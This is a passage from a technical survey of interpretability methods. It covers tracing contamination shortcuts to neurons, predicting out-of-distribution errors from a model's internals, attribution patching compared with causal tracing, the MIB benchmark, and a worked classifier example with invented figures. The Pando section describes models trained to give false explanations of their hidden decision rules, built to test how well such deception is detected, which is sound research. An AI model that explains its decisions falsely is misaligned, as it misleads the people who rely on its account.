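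They contaminated some copies of each model by fine-tuning them on half the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned other copies on unrelated or legitimate training data. They then looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between contaminated and uncontaminated copies given the same questions. This comparison shows only correlation, so they followed it with a causal test.

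For the causal test, they replaced groups of 512 neighbouring neurons with their activations from the original base model. A mathematical solution is many tokens long, so they ran the two models side by side and repeated the replacement for every new token. Each group received the score

C = (drop in the contaminated model's accuracy) + 1 − (drop in the uncontaminated model's accuracy).

If patching lowers the contaminated model's result from 80% to 50% and the uncontaminated model's from 20% to 18%, the score is 0.30 + 1 − 0.02 = 1.28. A high score therefore requires patching to lower the first result a lot and the second only a little.

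Patching about 5,000 neurons (1.4% of those in Llama 2 and 1.1% in Mistral) removed most of the inflation. The table shows accuracy on the contaminated half of the test before and after patching.

| Extra training data | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 18.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
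| Test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% |
| GSM8K's own training questions | 35.0% | 28.5% | 49.6% | 45.3% |
| General instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% | 42.5% | 43.0% |

This is good causal evidence that the neurons support the inflated scores. It is less certain that they are specifically shortcut neurons, because patching in activations from the base model partly undoes fine-tuning and could remove real learning along with memorised answers.

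In the fourth row of the table, patching removed 4.3 of the 9.6 points that Mistral had gained from legitimate training questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute such losses to a shortcut based on the benchmark's format. But the same training had raised Mistral's accuracy on a separate set of mathematics problems from 31.8% to 42.8%, so it had also taught the model something useful.

Patching did limited damage to performance on other tasks. It changed Llama 2's scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 1.7 points, though scores on another set of arithmetic problems rose or fell by up to 5.4 points. Patching the neurons found with GSM8K also reduced an inflated score on a different contaminated benchmark from 83.2% to 38.5%, compared with 29.1% for the base model. These neurons therefore probably do not store the answers to particular questions.

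Zhu and colleagues repeated the method on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, where it reduced an inflated score of 90.0% to 67.9%, compared with 61.0% for the base model. They had to find a new set of neurons because the sets differ greatly between architectures. For each architecture, the search took 78 hours on three graphics cards.

### Predicting failures on new data

All these studies look for the mechanism behind a shortcut. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead checked whether a model was using the intended solution, and predicted an error when it was not. They worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

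One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. A model that solves it properly has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Huang and colleagues used interventions to find the parts of an activation that hold these intermediate results. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then tests a new question as follows:

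1. Run the model on the new question and save the part of the activation that should hold an intermediate result.
2. Copy that part into the model's runs on several questions that it is known to answer correctly.
3. Count how often the output changes as it should if the copied part holds the right result.

If the output is as expected in nine out of ten runs, the score is 0.9. A low score means the intermediate result is missing or unclear, so the model is less likely to answer the new question correctly.

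The researchers compared this with the model's confidence and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. They measured each method by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a correctly answered question above an incorrectly answered one. The table gives the results for the price task, including an out-of-distribution test with a different currency symbol.

| Method | i.i.d. test | o.o.d. test |
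|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence (first few tokens) | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar data, but its advantage disappeared when the currency changed. It had evidently learned its own shortcut, relying on features that predicted correctness only in the original format. Across five tasks, counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of ten out-of-distribution tests.

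The predictions are correlational, but Huang and colleagues used interventions to choose the features they are based on. Their results suggest that features chosen for their causal role carry over to new data better than features chosen only for predictive accuracy. But some activations in early layers had large effects on the output and still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computed them correctly even when its final answer was wrong.

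The method also requires knowing how the model solves the task. On MMLU, whose questions share little besides their multiple-choice format, the method scored 0.785 on the i.i.d. test, compared with 0.810 for confidence. Because the method tests for the intended mechanism, a low score does not show which shortcut, if any, the model used.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) connects internal mechanisms to generalisation. It identifies circuits with attribution patching, a gradient approximation to causal tracing.

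### Larger models and reasoning

Very little published work traces shortcuts in models with more than about 8 billion parameters, or in models that reason at length before answering. The closest example is *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which investigates why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers. This form of training rewards a model when a program can confirm its answer, as in mathematics.

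Its path patching experiments swap activations between questions the model appears to have memorised and questions it appears to solve by reasoning. This comparison is less controlled than replacing one actor's name with another, because memorised and unmemorised questions can also differ in subject, wording and difficulty.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* also measures how early in the network the model's answer forms. It applies the model's output layer to the activations in each intermediate layer and compares the resulting word probabilities with the final ones. If they already match in an early layer, the later layers change the answer little. This measurement is correlational, and an early match might come from recalling a memorised answer or from an easy question.

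Reasoning makes tracing harder because a cue can influence the answer through hundreds of generated tokens. Copying one activation may change the next token. The model then writes a different solution, and the two runs no longer match position by position. Zhu and colleagues handled long outputs by repeating their intervention at every token, but this measures the intervention's total effect on accuracy without showing the step at which the shortcut entered the reasoning.

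*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that tests how much can be learned about the reliability of a reasoning model's answers from its internals. Participants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a kind of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will solve most of the altered versions. The organisers planned to use 180 problems and at least eight leading models from an earlier competition.

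Štefánik and colleagues first tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results varied by about 8 and 10 points, respectively, so the probe's advantage over guessing is uncertain. Both methods are correlational and cannot identify the shortcut behind a failure. The team scheduled the final results for December 2026.

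## Comparing gradient saliency and causal tracing on the same models

Attribution patching connects the two methods. Like causal tracing, it compares a model's activations on two inputs, but it uses a gradient to estimate what replacing an activation would do. Let a be a component's activation on the original input, a′ its activation on the counterfactual input, and M the output measure, such as a logit difference. Causal tracing measures

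true effect = M(a′) − M(a).

Attribution patching estimates this as

estimated effect = g · (a′ − a),

where g is the gradient of M with respect to the activation on the original input.

The same formula applies to input embeddings. Replacing a word's embedding xᵢ with a baseline bᵢ has an estimated effect of gᵢ · (bᵢ − xᵢ). This is gradient times input relative to the baseline, with the sign reversed. A baseline of zeros gives ordinary gradient times input, again with the sign reversed. If the baseline is another actor's name with the same number of tokens, running the model with the replacement, rather than estimating its effect, is the same as editing the text.

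Attribution patching is attractive because it takes less compute than causal tracing. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, while causal tracing needs one forward pass for each component it tests. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, far too many to replace one at a time.

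### When the estimate fails

Suppose that an attention head in a review classifier adds 2w to the logit difference for "negative", where w is the attention weight it gives to an actor's name. The weight depends on an attention score s, measured relative to the rest of the text:

w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The gradient of the head's contribution with respect to s is 2w(1 − w). A neutral name lowers s. The table compares the true effect on the logit difference with several estimates, for a small and a large drop in s.

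| Method | s falls from 1 to 0.5 | s falls from 6 to −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replacement | −0.22 | −1.76 |
| Attribution patching | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| One gradient, taken halfway | −0.22 | −1.68 |
| Average of five gradients along the way | −0.22 | −1.77 |
| One second-order step | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.22 | −1.84 |

Attribution patching works well for the small drop. At s = 6, the head already gives the name 99.8% of its attention, so the gradient is almost zero and the estimate misses nearly all of a large effect. Gradient saliency has the same saturation problem at the input.

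Kramár and colleagues correct this error with a method called AtP*. When the counterfactual changes a head's attention scores, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, and multiplying this change by the gradient of 2 gives the true effect of −1.76. Correcting every head takes less computation than two forward passes.

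AtP* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimates the reduction as 1.0 instead of 0.9, the two parts cancel and the component appears to have no effect. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer responsible for the reduction reveals the direct effect.

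On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching needed less compute to find the most influential components than the other approximations Kramár and colleagues tried, and the attention correction helped further. They recommend using attribution patching to choose candidates, then measuring each candidate's effect by actually replacing its activation. This second step removes false positives but cannot find components left off the list, so they also replace random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be. They evaluated how well the methods ranked components, not how accurately the methods estimated the size of each effect.

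Another correction, adapted from integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. It works well in the table, and even a single gradient at the midpoint comes close. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of interventions on learned directions, also found that midpoint gradients gave a better estimate than gradients at the original activation.

### Estimating the error

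Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes:

corrected effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here δ = a′ − a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. They also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate, and suggest distrusting estimates that score above 0.3. In the example above, the score is 0.12 for the small drop and 4.0 for the large one, so this threshold correctly identifies the large drop as the unreliable case. But a single correction still fails on the large drop, because the function is nearly flat where the calculation starts. Splitting the change into five steps works much better.

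Their tests on real models compare the estimated effect of each attention head with the effect measured by exact replacement. The table gives the average error for the five most influential heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The names task is the one with John and Mary.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients |
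|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

The corrections nearly eliminated the error on some tasks but barely helped with factual recall. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 heads would have missed it. Attribution patching underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

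Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the heads that the reliability score flags. But the score already requires the second-order term, so flagging a head takes about as much compute as correcting it. Replacing the head's activation and running one forward pass takes less compute and leaves no approximation error, so it is the better check for a short list of heads.

The quality of the approximation also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact replacement on two models that control robots. In one of them, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changes to direction words, but exact replacement gave a negative effect.

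### Integrated gradients and tracing on factual prompts

Meng and colleagues compared causal tracing with integrated gradients in the appendix to their study of GPT-2 XL. They computed integrated gradients for each internal activation, using 50 points, and plotted the length of the resulting vector. For the same example prompts, causal tracing highlighted the last token of the subject and the middle MLPs. The integrated gradients were scattered across the network and showed neither pattern.

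They conclude that tracing is more informative, but their evidence is a handful of heat maps with no numerical score. The comparison is also uneven, because they restored ten layers at a time in the MLP traces but computed the gradients for one activation at a time. Taking the length of a vector also discards the sign of each contribution. The result is a good reason not to substitute a gradient heat map for a trace, but it doesn't show that gradients are generally worse at finding components.

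### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide a much larger comparison. Their benchmark covers the names task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, using GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Each method scores the edges of the network, meaning the connections between components. The researchers keep the highest-scoring edges as a circuit and give all the others their activations from a counterfactual input. They then calculate

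faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component has its counterfactual activation. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6.4/8 = 0.8.

They repeat this for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. One summary score, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. For a network with a known circuit, they instead report the AUC for ranking true edges above false ones.

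| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact replacement of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients between the two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
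| Integrated gradients between activations, layer by layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Integrating gradients between the two inputs performed best on average across the benchmark. More surprisingly, both gradient approximations often beat the exact measurement they approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran exact replacement, which was slow, on fewer examples, and because the effect of replacing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing thousands together. Too few examples should push the AUC on the known circuit towards 0.5, but it was 0.28. Something else must have gone wrong there, so the result is weak evidence that gradients are better than exact tracing in general.

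When attribution patching used average activations as replacements instead of counterfactual ones, its distance on GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Part of the increase reflects the scoring, which itself uses counterfactual activations.

Later entries to the benchmark sometimes improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports good results from averaging several methods and from discarding edges whose scores change sign between samples of the data. Discarding these edges worked about as well as integrated gradients on most tasks but much worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients.

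All these methods need counterfactual inputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, instead look for gradient directions that paraphrases of the same prompt have in common. On GPT-2 and a small Pythia model, their results were comparable to or better than those of attribution patching. The lack of contrasting inputs is a drawback for diagnosing shortcuts, though, because paraphrases of a review that keep both the actor's name and the opinion cannot separate the components that respond to the name from those that respond to the opinion.

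### Pando: planted rules in models that don't explain themselves

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built the *Pando* benchmark to test whether interpretability methods help someone discover which parts of an input a model uses. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to answer yes or no using a hidden decision rule. An input might describe a car by ten fields, such as colour, price and mileage, and the rule depends on one to four of them.

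Some copies learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation based on other fields, and some were not trained to give explanations. GPT-5.1 then received ten inputs, the model's answers and usually the output of one interpretability method, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs.

The table gives the accuracy of these predictions and the F1 score for identifying the right fields, which penalises missing and extra fields. The Grad-L2 scores use the "yes" minus "no" logit difference and are summed over the tokens in each field. Relevance patching is a related method that modifies the backward pass.

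| Information besides the ten answers | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, false explanation | Field F1, no explanation | Field F1, false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% | 64.2% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 73.1% | 65.7% | 56.2% |
| Grad-L2 | 77.9% | 77.6% | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.7% | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| Attribution graph | 73.3% | 75.5% | 60.2% | 65.6% |

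When the models had learned to give truthful explanations, those explanations gave the best accuracy, 81.8%. Otherwise, only the gradient methods consistently helped. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores varied mainly with whether a field was part of the rule. Scores from reading intermediate layers varied mostly with which field it was, whether or not the rule used it.

The result partly extends the earlier finding about Grad-L2 from BERT to a decoder model, and from invented tokens to ordinary words. But Grad-L2 helped much more with finding the fields than with predicting the answers. A program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers, without access to the model's internals, reached 77.1% and 78.5% accuracy, about the same as Grad-L2. Saliency can identify a price field without showing that the rule changes at $20,000.

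*Pando* did not test causal tracing, so it does not settle whether saliency or causal tracing is better. The attribution graph in the table comes from circuit-tracer, software that estimates connections between learned features and does not copy activations between runs. Shortcuts in free text are also harder to find than rules over ten labelled fields.

### Why the methods disagree

Some disagreements follow from the formulas. Grad-L2 gives the largest effect that a small change of a fixed length can have, and a real replacement may do much less. In the earlier example, "Eastwood" had the gradient (3, −4) and a Grad-L2 score of 5. Replacing it with a name whose embedding differs by (0.8, 0.6) has an estimated effect of 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, even though the word is salient. The classifier might respond the same way to both actors, so the researcher should try several other names before concluding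 that the name doesn't matter.

The review may also contain two cues, either of which is enough, so that the answer changes only when an edit removes both.

Saturation can cause the opposite disagreement by giving a decisive word low saliency. Editing the review then provides better evidence, because it measures the change the researcher cares about.

Causal tracing can find a component that strongly affects the answer but has nothing to do with a shortcut. For example, an attention head that moves information about words such as "terrible" to the end of a review should affect the answer. The same head may also move information about an actor's name, so a large effect in one experiment does not show what else the head does. To separate the two roles, researchers can compare the head's effect on pairs of reviews that differ only in the name with its effect on pairs that differ only in the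 opinion.

Neither method can show that a cue is illegitimate. An actor's name in a film review, which is a shortcut, could have the same saliency score as an insult in a toxic comment, which is legitimate evidence, and could affect the prediction through the same attention heads.

### A full diagnosis of one classifier

Suppose a housing office has trained the smallest GPT-2 to label tenants' emails "urgent" or "routine". The office collected its training data during a winter when the boiler in a building called Harbour House kept failing, so most emails from there were urgent. The office has since replaced the boiler. All the figures that follow are invented.

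The developers calculate Grad-L2 for every word in 2,000 emails and average the scores for each word. "Flood", "gas" and "Harbour" rank near the top, while the names of other buildings do not. The developers decide that urgency should depend on the problem, not the address, so they suspect that the model uses "Harbour" as a shortcut. If "Harbour" had ranked no higher than the other building names, they would have had no reason to single it out, but the model could still have relied on it, because saturation can make the gradient small even for a word the model uses.

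To test the hypothesis that the classifier relies on the name Harbour House, the developers replace it with another building's name in 200 of these emails. The logit difference for "urgent" falls by 1.9 on average, and 62 answers change. As a control, they swap two other buildings' names in 200 more emails, which shifts the logit difference by 0.1 and changes four answers. The hypothesis would have failed if the first shift had been no larger than the second. As in UNMASK, the developers also have to check that the edits leave the correct labels unchanged.

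To locate the route, the developers use attribution patching on 50 of the edited pairs to rank all 144 attention heads, then test the top ten by exact replacement. Three heads have large effects, and replacing all three together removes 70% of the name's influence. Replacing the 134 heads outside the top ten together removes only 15%, so the ranking probably did not miss an important head, though backup heads could still hide some effects. If exact replacement of the top heads had changed little, the proposed route would have been wrong, and the developers would have had to examine the MLPs or larger groups of heads.

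They then test the three heads on 50 new pairs of emails that differ only in the problem, such as a dripping tap and a collapsed ceiling. Two of the heads have almost no effect, but one has a large effect. The third head carries legitimate evidence as well as the building's name, so switching it off would probably damage the classifier.

**Testing a repair.** The developers replace the outputs of the two more specialised heads with their averages and test the classifier on 1,000 emails from the following winter, when Harbour House had no more emergencies than anywhere else. Accuracy on routine emails from Harbour House rises from 58% to 85%, while accuracy on all other emails falls from 91% to 90%. The repair would have failed if accuracy on the routine Harbour House emails had stayed low or accuracy on the others had dropped sharply. That would not have refuted the earlier finding that the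 classifier used the name, since other heads might have compensated.

The developers should also test simpler repairs on the same emails, such as replacing every building name with a placeholder before classification. That repair needs only the first two steps. Tracing is more useful when the cue is hard to remove from the text, or when the developers want to know whether retraining has removed the route or only weakened it.

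| Step | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency for 2,000 emails | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Edited emails and controls | 400 | 0 |
| Attribution patching on 50 pairs | 100 | 50 |
| Exact replacement of ten heads, then the top three together | 550 | 0 |
| Replacement of the other 134 heads together | 50 | 0 |
| Three heads on pairs with different problems | 250 | 0 |
| O.o.d. test before and after the repair | 2,000 | 0 |
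| Total | 5,350 | 2,050 |

Testing all 144 heads exactly on the 50 pairs would have taken 7,200 forward passes, which is feasible for a model this small. The advantage of gradients grows with the number of components. The same GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons, so replacing each one separately on 50 pairs would take about 1.8 million forward passes. Attribution patching would still need only 100 forward passes and 50 backward passes.
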